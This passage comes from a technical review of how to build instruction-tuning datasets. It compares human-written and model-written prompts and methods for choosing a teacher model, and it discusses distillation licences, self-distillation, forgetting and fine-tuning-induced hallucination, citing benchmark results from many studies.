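The human instructions still clearly beat Magpie on two of the three measures, so leaked questions do not explain the whole difference. But these sets again have different teachers, and the paper gives no MT-Bench score with the leaked questions removed. Neither paper compares human-written and model-written instructions using the same teacher, sets of equal size and a test free of leaked questions. WebR-Pro also beats the human set on two measures, although its full version has only 87,498 examples.

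This is moderate evidence that LMSYS instructions are better than Magpie's for general conversation. Ma and colleagues conclude that human instructions are better than model-written ones in general, but this is not good evidence for that broader claim.

### The Japanese experiments

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five student models on human-written instructions machine-translated into Japanese. Two of the models had extra training in Japanese. The comparison data was Ja-Self-Instruct, 52,002 examples that GPT-4 wrote from a small set of human-written ones. On a Japanese version of MT-Bench, the models scored between 5.38 and 6.49 with the translated instructions and Gemma responses, and between 3.71 and 4.53 with Ja-Self-Instruct. With the translated instructions and Gemma responses, four of the five also beat the versions tuned by their own developers.

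With 52,002 examples in each set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.15 when trained on the translated human instructions and 3.85 when trained on Ja-Self-Instruct. Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B, a version of that model with further pretraining on Japanese text, scored 5.71 and 4.53. The scores for llm-jp-3-13b were 5.64 and 4.91, though the paper's main results give 3.71 for what seems to be the same Ja-Self-Instruct run. With either figure, the gaps are larger than in English. They don't isolate the effect of the instructions, because GPT-4 wrote the responses in Ja-Self-Instruct and Gemma wrote those in the other set. The results do show that translated human requests are usable, which matters for languages without large chat logs.

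Fine-tuning taught the student models to follow Japanese instructions but added little knowledge about Japan. It barely changed their scores on a group of Japanese academic tasks, while further pretraining raised them considerably. Llama-3.1-8B tuned on the Japanese data did about as well on the Japanese MT-Bench as Swallow tuned on the English data, despite having less knowledge about Japan. That difference in knowledge showed in the humanities category, which covers Japanese history, finance and social manners. The writing, role-play and science categories did not require further pretraining.

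### Whether the pairing matters at all

Sceptics can point to Response Tuning, in which An and colleagues delete the instructions and train on the responses alone. If student models do nearly as well without any instructions, it seems unlikely to matter much who wrote them.

Human evaluators compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained only on responses with versions trained on full instruction-response pairs, using 805 test instructions and three training sets. They judged 72% to 82% of the comparisons a tie, preferred the full-pair model in 13% to 21%, and preferred the response-only model in 4% to 7%. GPT-4, which had to pick a winner, chose the response-only model about 40% of the time. When the response-only model lost, it was often because the full-pair model's answer had a format that better suited the request. The response-only model was weaker still at arithmetic. After training on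 Alpaca, it solved 43.6% of GSM8K, compared with 51.0% for the full-pair model.

The Response Tuning results are strong evidence that a base model can already more or less match responses to requests, but much weaker evidence about where the instructions should come from. Every response in those training sets was written to answer an instruction, or at least chosen to go with one, and deleting the instruction afterwards does not undo its effect on the response. For example, if the instructions ask for poems, the student trains on poems even if it never sees the instructions. Human-written instructions could therefore work better because they lead the teacher to produce a better range of responses, and Response Tuning would not detect that.

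*MAIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that close pairing helps. It paired web passages with model-written instructions, using one model to predict instructions and another to predict responses, each trained partly on the other's output. It then kept the 16,800 pairs whose instructions best allowed a model to recover the passage. Llama-2-7B trained on these pairs, plus 3,200 human-written ones, won 58.2% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval, against 52.4% for the best rival method using data from the same web collection. On IFEval, which checks explicit requirements, it met every requirement in 20.2% of prompts, against 16.8% for the best rival. The filter selects different passages as well as better instructions, so some of the gain may come from the responses.

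### Where model-written instructions do better

In maths, code and science, the cleanest comparison shows no general advantage for human-written or model-written questions. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, collected questions from 27 code sources, 21 maths sources and 14 science sources. They took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions where a source was too small, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. They then trained a separate copy of the same 7B model on each set.

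The best maths source was written by a model and scored 58.8% on maths tests, while the second best was written by humans and scored 58.5%. In code, the best sources were contest problems and programming puzzles from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, both written by humans. In science, questions that a model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks scored 45.3%, and physics questions from Stack Exchange scored 43.2%. The differences between good and bad sources were far larger, with the weakest maths source listed scoring only 38.6%. A developer would learn more from testing several sources than from asking whether a human or a model wrote them.

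Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, report that model-written instructions clearly worked better than human-written ones, even in general conversation. Their method shows a model two human prompts of the same kind, has it list what they have in common, and asks it to plan and then write a new one. They used the prompts in preference training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote 64 responses to each prompt, a judge model scored them, and each set of prompts supplied 5,000 preference pairs. The scores below are averages across two benchmarks and two judges.

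| Source of the prompts | No filter | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Here the student's own model wrote every response, so the teacher can't explain the difference. The filtered model-written prompts also scored higher, 67.1 to 63.1, in a further round where the student produced fresh responses as training went on. These results weigh against those of Ma and colleagues, with two qualifications. First, they come from preference training, and SFT on a teacher's responses may behave differently. Second, the model-written prompts all derive from about 4,000 WildChat prompts that had already passed a quality filter, so the fairer comparison is with the filtered human prompts, over which the lead is 4.0 points. Without the planning step, model-written prompts did about as well as human ones.

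The gap is wider in the same paper's maths results. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem repeatedly and training favours attempts that reach the right answer. It averaged 44.6% on four maths and science tests after training on 893 hand-picked questions from an existing set, and 54.2% after training on the same number of model-written questions. Much of the advantage probably comes from how the model-written questions are checked. The generator writes an answer along with each question, a model then solves the question several times, and the question is kept only if the most common solution matches the generator's answer. This removes faulty questions and those too hard for Qwen3-4B to learn from.

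Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a much larger scale in *PromptCoT 2.0*, with 4.77 million model-written maths and programming problems. A 7B student trained on them solved 65.6% of the 2025 AIME, an American school maths contest, compared with 58.1% for the best human-written set. The two tied on the 2024 contest. However, the two sets used different teacher models. The only other set with the same teacher, a mixture of human-written and model-written questions, gave a much lower 37.3% on the 2025 contest, but it had only a quarter as many examples. The problem generator was trained on 15,586 human-written problems.

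### Choosing a source for the job

Model-written instructions suit subjects where a program or a vote among solutions can check the answer, because the developer can generate more than needed and discard the bad ones. A request for advice on a difficult colleague can't be checked this way. Models can also fill gaps in existing data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes adding 3,000 prompts about decisions under uncertainty, which its two existing sources mostly lacked. The researchers generated extra prompts and discarded those that were generic, had no clear decision-maker or allowed a stock answer.

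For a general assistant, a cleaned chat log is still the better starting point, mainly because people write more varied instructions than models do. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that model-written prompts lose variety unless the developer controls for it. To prevent this, it randomizes the length, phrasing, structure, precision and surface noise of each prompt, so that the student model doesn't train only on polished requests. Real users' prompts already vary in all these ways. But a developer who relies on a log should check it against the benchmarks and add multi-turn conversations, since the results above show that skipping either step causes problems.

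Many recent projects take the pattern of a request from people and have a model write the wording. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns real users' queries into templates and fills them in at very large scale. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) has a model infer what kind of person might have sent a human instruction, why, and about which document, and then write new instructions for other web documents in the same way. Llama-3-8B trained on the resulting million instructions performed about as well as models trained on ten times more data. People still influence the instructions in such datasets, although no user actually sent them.

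## Choosing the model that writes the responses

Once the instructions are clean, the developer needs to choose a model, called the teacher, to answer them. Experiments since 2024 show that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Nobody has a rule for reliably picking the best teacher in advance, although some checks that take little compute help.

### The same instructions, 54 teachers

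Feuer and Hegde used 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to answer the user messages in WildChat. The models range from 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, and each generated responses for over a million conversations. This took about 10,000 hours on H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or under 200 hours per model.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers and ran nine tests. The table shows four of the tests. The last two columns are percentages. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

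| Teacher | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.86 | 41.0 | 37 | 30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.23 | 24.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.26 | 21.1 | 38 | 33 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini (52B) | 6.05 | 25.1 | 26 | 29 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 6.05 | 13.4 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 6.03 | 17.3 | 29 | 30 |

The choice of teacher greatly affected the students' chat scores but barely affected their knowledge scores. On AlpacaEval 2, the best student scored three times as high as the worst, while the MMLU-Pro scores were all within four points of each other. Larger teachers did not reliably produce better students. Command R+, the largest of the six, produced the weakest student on AlpacaEval 2, and the 8B Llama model did roughly as well as the 70B one.

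The teacher's own scores were not a much better guide. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are practically tied on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, yet their students scored 41.0 and 24.9. Feuer and Hegde also compared the two teachers and their students on six benchmarks. The higher-scoring teacher had the better student on three of them, as chance would predict. Six comparisons between one pair of teachers can't rule out a fairly strong link, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't simply take the top model from a leaderboard. Feuer and Hegde's explanation is that students pick up a teacher's style, which judge models reward, far more readily than its knowledge.

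Mixing responses from two teachers brought no overall gain. A student trained on 500,000 conversations scored 41.7 on AlpacaEval 2 when Qwen2.5-72B wrote the responses, 27.4 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote them, and 39.9 when each wrote half. The mixture beat both single teachers on MT-Bench (6.82 against 6.51 and 6.39), but the student's average over all nine tests was no higher than with the better teacher alone. Mixing two smaller teachers gave a similar result.

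Feuer and Hegde used these comparisons to build RE-WILD, their own SFT mixture:

| Part of RE-WILD | Conversations |
|---|---|
| WildChat, with responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 246,750 |
| MMLU's auxiliary training questions | 99,800 |
| Algebra problems from Tulu 3's data | 20,000 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on average across nine tests when trained on RE-WILD than on Tulu 3's SFT mixture, which is about two and a half times as large. The comparison slightly favors RE-WILD because Feuer and Hegde had chosen the teacher by its students' scores on the same tests. They had also added RE-WILD's two smaller parts to strengthen knowledge and maths, which several of those tests measure.

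### When a larger model is a worse teacher

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 teachers, the models that write the responses. They had 19 open-weight models answer 100,000 Magpie instructions, then trained five small base models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters) on each set of responses. Their main score averages the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Both benchmarks rely on a judge model.

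Larger teachers were often worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma-2-9B, for example, beat Gemma-2-27B with almost every student. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox and checked it on a bigger student, Llama-3.1-8B. These scores average three win rates:

| Teacher family | Student's score, by size of teacher |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 13.74, 7B: 21.61, 14B: 21.10, 32B: 20.14, 72B: 30.99 |
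| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 14.25, 70B: 17.91, 405B: 16.30 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 17.45, 9B: 24.00, 27B: 25.00 |

"Paradox" is a little strong for this, because the largest Qwen2.5 model is by far the best teacher in its family, and many of the cases where a larger teacher did worse involve small gaps. When Xu and colleagues trained one student on four random samples of the same data, its average score ranged from 12.52 to 13.43, so a gap of less than a point may be noise. Llama-3.1-405B trailed the 70B model by less than a point with four of the five small students and led with the fifth. It is safer to conclude that a teacher almost six times as large brought no reliable gain, which still matters because larger models cost more to run.

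GPT-4 did surprisingly badly as a teacher. Xu and colleagues compared it with six open-weight teachers on 100,000 instructions, some human-written and some model-written. The student trained on GPT-4's responses averaged 5.72, compared with 8.62 for the next-weakest student and 16.15 for Qwen2.5-72B's. They suggest this is because GPT-4 writes shorter responses, which the judge scores lower. Length probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4's student also came last on the length-corrected score, with 6.63 against 9.52 for the next-weakest. GPT-4's age may also have mattered, since it first appeared in March 2023, a year and a half before Qwen2.5.

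The ranking of teachers also depends on the benchmark. Ma and colleagues got better MT-Bench scores with Llama-3.1-405B's responses than with Gemma-2-27B's for every student. Xu and colleagues compared the same two teachers with Llama-3.1-8B as the student, and Gemma's responses scored higher, 25.00 to 16.30. The two studies also used different instructions, but that can't fully explain the reversal, because Gemma's responses also scored higher on WildBench and length-corrected AlpacaEval when Ichinose and colleagues retested Ma's data.

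Both groups found that a teacher from the student's own family tends to help. In Feuer and Hegde's tests, Qwen2-7B averaged 0.43 over the nine benchmarks with a Qwen teacher of its own size and 0.39 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a Llama student, the choice between these teachers made almost no difference (0.35 against 0.36). Of the teachers Xu and colleagues tried with Gemma-2-2B, a tuned version of Gemma-2-2B itself worked best.

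### Reasoning models and agents

Those experiments used ordinary chat models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers train student models on both the working and the answer. Here too, a stronger model does not reliably make a better teacher.

In 2025, Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Across eight tests, students trained on QwQ's responses averaged 1.9 points higher than those trained on R1's when the training questions were about code, and 2.6 points higher when they were about maths. R1 is the stronger model, scoring 8 to 23 points higher than QwQ on three of those tests.

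Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had eleven teacher models each solve 5,000 maths problems, then trained five student base models on each set of solutions. They repeated everything three times and averaged the results. The table shows five of the teachers and three of the students, with scores averaged over four maths tests.

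| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 24.4 |

Qwen-3-4B-Thinking has under 1% of R1's parameters but was about as good a teacher for the first two students and a better one for the third. OpenAI's 120B open-weight model was a worse teacher than its 20B one for all five students. Across the 11 teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's own score and the student's averaged only 0.23, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between the teacher's size and the student's score averaged 0.01. Four of the five students are Qwen models, which may favour Qwen teachers, but the LLaMA student also did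 best with Qwen-3-4B-Thinking.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models as teachers for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. All five attempted the same programming and terminal tasks, and Qwen3-8B was trained separately on 10,000 recorded attempts from each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the benchmarks but the weakest teacher. Its student averaged 11.94%, while the other four students scored between 16.45% and 18.59%. The paper doesn't explain why. The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of teacher, with averages ranging from 2.00% to 18.78% across 95 sources of tasks.

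*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism for long responses. The student trains on the teacher's steps, but in use it has to continue from its own. Small differences in style add up over a long chain, until the student reaches a point unlike anything in its training data. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring the mismatch by showing the student part of a correct solution, letting it finish many times, and counting how often it gets the right answer. If the student rarely succeeds, it can't make use of that teacher's working, even if the working is correct. Ordinary chat responses are shorter, so errors have less room to accumulate, and other causes probably contribute there too.

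### Estimating the fit before training

Training a student on every candidate's responses is the surest test, but it is expensive when there are many candidates. Xu and colleagues propose a score that needs no training, the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward:

CAR = r / (1 + β · L)

Here r is the average score that a reward model (a model that rates each response with a single number) gives the teacher's responses. L is the student's average loss on those responses before training, so it is high when the student assigns them low probability. The constant β sets how much L counts, and Xu and colleagues use 3.

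In an invented example, teacher A's responses have an average reward of 12 and a per-token loss of 1.0, while teacher B's have an average reward of 10 and a loss of 0.6. With β = 3, A's score is 12 / (1 + 3 × 1.0) = 3.0 and B's is 10 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 3.57, so B scores higher despite its lower reward. With β below about 0.7, A would score higher.

CAR's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the ranking of the trained students. The reward alone reached 0.87, so nearly all of the predictive power comes from a good reward model. With a weaker reward model, the adjustment made the average slightly worse, mainly because of one student, though both averages round to 0.80. When a reward model gives negative scores to poor responses, as many do, CAR also favours the less compatible of the bad teachers, because dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer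 to zero.

Yang and colleagues take a different view of mismatch. They argue that a useful response should surprise the student, since otherwise there is little to learn, but should still be something it might have written. Their Rank-Surprisal Ratio looks at each token in the response. A token's rank is 1 if the student thought it the most likely next token, 2 if it was second, and so on, with a ceiling of 100. Its surprisal is −log p, the same quantity that the SFT loss adds up. The score is

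RSR = (sum of ranks) / (sum of surprisals)

and lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. If it was the student's third choice, the ratio for that token is 3 / 4.6, or 0.65. If it was the fortieth choice, the ratio is 8.7. The loss treats the two cases alike, but RSR strongly prefers the first.

On the maths data, RSR had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' results, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. RSR works with only 200 responses per teacher. When Yang and colleagues used it to choose among six teachers, it picked the best one for three students and the second best for the other two. But it ranked the same teacher, Qwen-3-30B-Thinking, first for all five students, so the test doesn't show that RSR can match teachers to individual students. Yang and colleagues also tested it only on reasoning, and no comparable result exists for chat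 data.

### Sampling settings and best-of-N

The developer also has to decide how the teacher picks each token from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same instruction produces the same response every time. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and two settings control how often it picks less likely ones.

Temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the teacher picks the most likely token more often. Top-p limits the teacher to the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.8, the teacher chooses only between the first two tokens.

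Xu and colleagues found that higher values of both settings gave slightly better student models, and they suggest that the responses were more varied and richer in context. Best-of-N selection samples several responses to each instruction and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. Xu and colleagues sampled five responses per instruction from Gemma-2-9B at a temperature of 0.8 and scored them with a reward model.

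| Responses in the training data | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 13.92 | 17.42 |
| One random sample | 13.76 | 16.77 |
| Greedy decoding | 13.57 | 16.59 |
| Worst of five | 12.01 | 15.14 |

For the first student, picking the best of five responses raised the score by 0.16 points, well within the variation between random samples of data, and required generating five times as many responses. Picking the worst lowered the score by 1.75 points. A scorer is evidently more useful for catching bad responses than for finding excellent ones, so a developer with a limited budget might do better to discard the lowest-scoring responses than to generate five for every instruction. A better scorer might improve the result, since the reward model in this experiment was the weakest of the three that Xu and colleagues tested as predictors of a good teacher.

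For reasoning data, the choice of scorer mattered a good deal. Yang and colleagues collected 33 solutions to each problem, three from each of 11 teachers, and kept one. With Qwen-3-14B as the student, training on randomly chosen solutions gave a score of 70.2, compared with 73.4 for solutions picked by a judge model and 78.6 for those with the lowest RSR. Training on solutions from the best single teacher, without any selection, gave 77.4. Random choice effectively blends the 11 teachers, and it scored slightly below the single-teacher average of 71.5, which agrees with Feuer and Hegde's finding about mixing.

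A dataset can keep several responses to each question instead of choosing among them. Guha and colleagues found that using up to 16 answers per question worked about as well as using more questions, and sometimes better. Filtering the answers did not help. On maths data, keeping a random half gave an average of 41.6, while keeping the answers that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0.

### Licences and the distillation disputes

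A developer who wants to publish the result needs a teacher model whose terms allow it. Many AI companies forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Ma and colleagues wanted a dataset that others could use freely, which is one reason they discarded the original LMSYS responses, some of which came from proprietary models.

Open-weight models have conditions too. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for instance, lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs, but anyone who distributes such a model must begin its name with "Llama". Feuer and Hegde warn that each teacher model's licence may add restrictions to their data, so a dataset built from many teachers can carry many sets of terms.

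Training on another model's outputs, which the industry calls distillation, became a political dispute in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 35 times the number of examples in Ma and colleagues' dataset. Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but says these three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

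In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, alleging that they extracted 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, replies that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations aim to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

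On 8 September, US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain its models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These accusations come from competitors and a rival government, and counts of exchanges don't measure how much the accused companies' models gained from them.

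Martindale points out that companies find it hard to stop others from buying conversations from third parties, which is the detail most relevant to people who build hybrid datasets. Having an openly licensed model answer the instructions in a purchased log removes the provider's text, but that model may itself have been trained on a provider's responses. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was among the better teachers in Raoof and colleagues' comparison, and if the allegations are right, some of its habits may come from Claude.

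### A procedure for choosing

The evidence supports testing several candidates cheaply over trusting any one measure of quality. A reasonable order is:

1. Read the licences and terms first, since this costs no computing and can rule out candidates at once. Check whether the terms allow training on outputs, publishing them and using the resulting model commercially.
2. Draw up a shortlist of perhaps five teachers. Include a mid-sized model, one from the student's own family and one from outside it, as well as the strongest model that the licences allow.
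3. Have each teacher answer the same 200 instructions, drawn at random from the real dataset. For chat data, compare the average scores from a strong reward model; for long reasoning, compute RSR as well. Use the results to drop clear losers, because neither score is accurate enough to separate close candidates.
4. Run a pilot with the two or three that remain. Have each answer about 10,000 instructions and train the actual student on the responses. At Feuer and Hegde's average rates, this takes about three H100-hours per teacher for an 8B student. Repeat it with a different sample of instructions to see how large the noise is.
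5. Test the pilot students on more than one benchmark, including at least one that doesn't depend on a judge model. If two teachers are close, take the cheaper one and spend the savings on more instructions.

None of the benchmark comparisons above measured how the students handle dangerous requests, moral disagreements or users in distress, which the teacher's responses also largely determine. Before paying for hundreds of thousands of responses, the developer should read how each finalist answers a few dozen instructions of these kinds.

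## Training a model on responses it wrote itself

A teacher from the student's own model family often works well, and the closest match is the student itself. Developers can have the student, or an earlier version of it, answer the instructions and then train it on those answers. The student can still improve because developers can make these answers better than its usual ones, for example by showing it a reference answer or by discarding its mistakes. Training on text that the student already gives a high probability also changes it less, so it keeps more of its other skills.

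Researchers call training a model on its own responses self-distillation. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term whenever the teacher is the same model as the student (the model being trained), an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. A response is on-policy if the student produced it in its current state, partway through training.

### How unfamiliar text erases skills

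The SFT loss pushes the student hardest towards the tokens it gave the lowest probability. Responses from another model, the teacher, contain more of these tokens than the student's own responses do, and many of them only reflect the teacher's style. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) measures the difference as a premium, which is the student's average loss per token on the teacher's text minus its average loss per token on its own text in the same situation.

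These updates change parameters that the student also uses for other tasks, which can make it worse at them. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by having the student rewrite the responses in its training data. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat, which was already trained as an assistant, each instruction with its original response as a "reference answer", and asked it to write its own response guided by the reference. For maths problems, they kept the rewrite only if its final answer matched the original's. They then trained the same model on either the original or the rewritten responses.

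| Training data | Tool use | Maths | Code | Safe under attack | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Tool-use set, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Tool-use set, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| Dolly, original | 8.0 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
| Dolly, rewritten | 16.1 | 26.3 | 14.6 | 72.7 | 57.5 |

"Safe under attack" is the percentage of harmful requests the model handled safely when the researchers added text designed to break its restrictions. People wrote Dolly's responses, which contain almost nothing harmful, yet training on them cut this figure from 88.9% to 26.5%. Evidently, text from any outside author can do this damage. Rewriting the responses prevented most of the drop. When Yang and colleagues mixed original and rewritten responses, the model forgot less as the share of rewritten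 ones increased.

The experiment was small, with most runs using at most a few thousand examples and LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Responses were classified as safe or unsafe by keyword search, and part of the drop in AlpacaEval scores is probably due to shorter answers. The experiment also started with a finished assistant. A base model has few refusals and little chat behaviour to lose, so this benefit matters most to developers adding to an existing assistant.

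Later work supports the link between unfamiliar text and worse training results. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) compared three sources of summaries for training small Qwen models. Summaries from Qwen3-14B worked better than those from GPT-5-mini or human experts, and the small models also gave them the highest probability. The summaries may also have differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

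### Old responses stop being the student's own

Training a student on its own responses does not protect its performance on other tasks indefinitely. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen assistants on one task at a time and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests. They compared training on correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, training on correct responses the student wrote before training began, and reinforcement learning, where the student writes new responses throughout.

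Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 11.1 points on MMLU when trained on the 70B teacher's responses, but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing on other tasks. On IFEval, training on the teacher's responses produced a larger gain than reinforcement learning (25.2 points versus 18.4), but also a larger loss on other tasks (27.8 versus 3.4). Training on the student's own initial responses for IFEval caused less forgetting than training on the teacher's, but much more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain.

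Generating fresh responses at the start of every epoch, or pass through the data, largely solved the problem. Two Qwen students trained this way did at least as well on the target task as when trained on the teacher's responses, with little or no forgetting. Fresh responses may help because the first epoch changes the student, so the responses it wrote before training are in effect another model's text. Yang's rewrites also came from the starting model, but the training was probably gentler. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, also reduced forgetting, but the student learned less of the target task.

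The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. SFT averages this measure over the training text, so the model has to assign probability to everything in that text and may take it from older behaviour. Reinforcement learning averages it over text the model wrote itself. In a toy simulation by Chen and colleagues, where bell curves represent old and new skills, the SFT version lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old skill, while the reinforcement learning version lost almost none. When the model had only one curve to move, the reinforcement learning version lost more, so the explanation depends on the model being able to store the two skills separately.

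A finance experiment in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) shows how much the student's involvement can matter. These are the changes in a 1.7B model's scores:

| Source of the training signal | Finance | General skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | +28.1 | −8.7 |
| Responses written by the teacher | +24.5 | −5.7 |
| Teacher's feedback on text the student began | +25.3 | −2.6 |

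*On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test closer to ordinary hybrid data. The company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents and mixed in chat data to preserve the model's conversational skills. The chat data paired instructions from Tulu 3's data with new responses. Qwen3-8B's own responses preserved those skills better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B.

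### Facts the student does not know

A teacher can also state facts that the student has never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on such facts encourages hallucinations, which are confident false statements. They asked the model short factual questions, each with ten different sets of worked examples. Each set produced one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

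They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. When training used only unknown facts and stopped at peak performance, the model correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about facts it had reliably known, but after 50 epochs it correctly answered 55.8%. Training on facts it sometimes got right gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, which barely fell with longer training.

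Developers rarely train for 50 epochs. When training stopped after five to ten, removing the unknown facts from a mixed set made almost no difference, so a short run on a large hybrid dataset probably does less damage than the 50-epoch runs did. Gekhman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that used data closer to a real assistant's. Training a model on responses it wrote using retrieved documents made it less factual than training it on responses it wrote without them, perhaps because the documents introduced new facts.

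Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

New facts seem to cause forgetting mainly by interfering with similar old ones, rather than by teaching the model a general habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding invented facts. Facts about things with realistic names caused heavy forgetting, but even a million facts about things with random codes for names caused almost none. A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases.

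But their experiment counts only questions that the model could answer before, so it can't rule out more guessing on questions the model could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite evidence for this from Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way their training data responds to unfamiliar examples. If a teacher answers those examples confidently, the student is likely to answer confidently when it doesn't know.

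Kaplan and colleagues' remedy keeps the outside responses but adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L(SFT) + λ · KL(snapshot ‖ student)

The snapshot is a frozen copy of the student from early in training. The penalty, weighted by a constant λ, grows as the student's token probabilities move away from the copy's. Adding the penalty reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the student learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 Alpaca examples, it reduced the fall from the peak from 7.4 points to 1.7, with no drop in AlpacaEval score.

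Rewriting the reference answer as Yang and colleagues did probably would not help here, because the model is given that answer and can copy an unfamiliar fact from it into a sentence that is otherwise in its own style.

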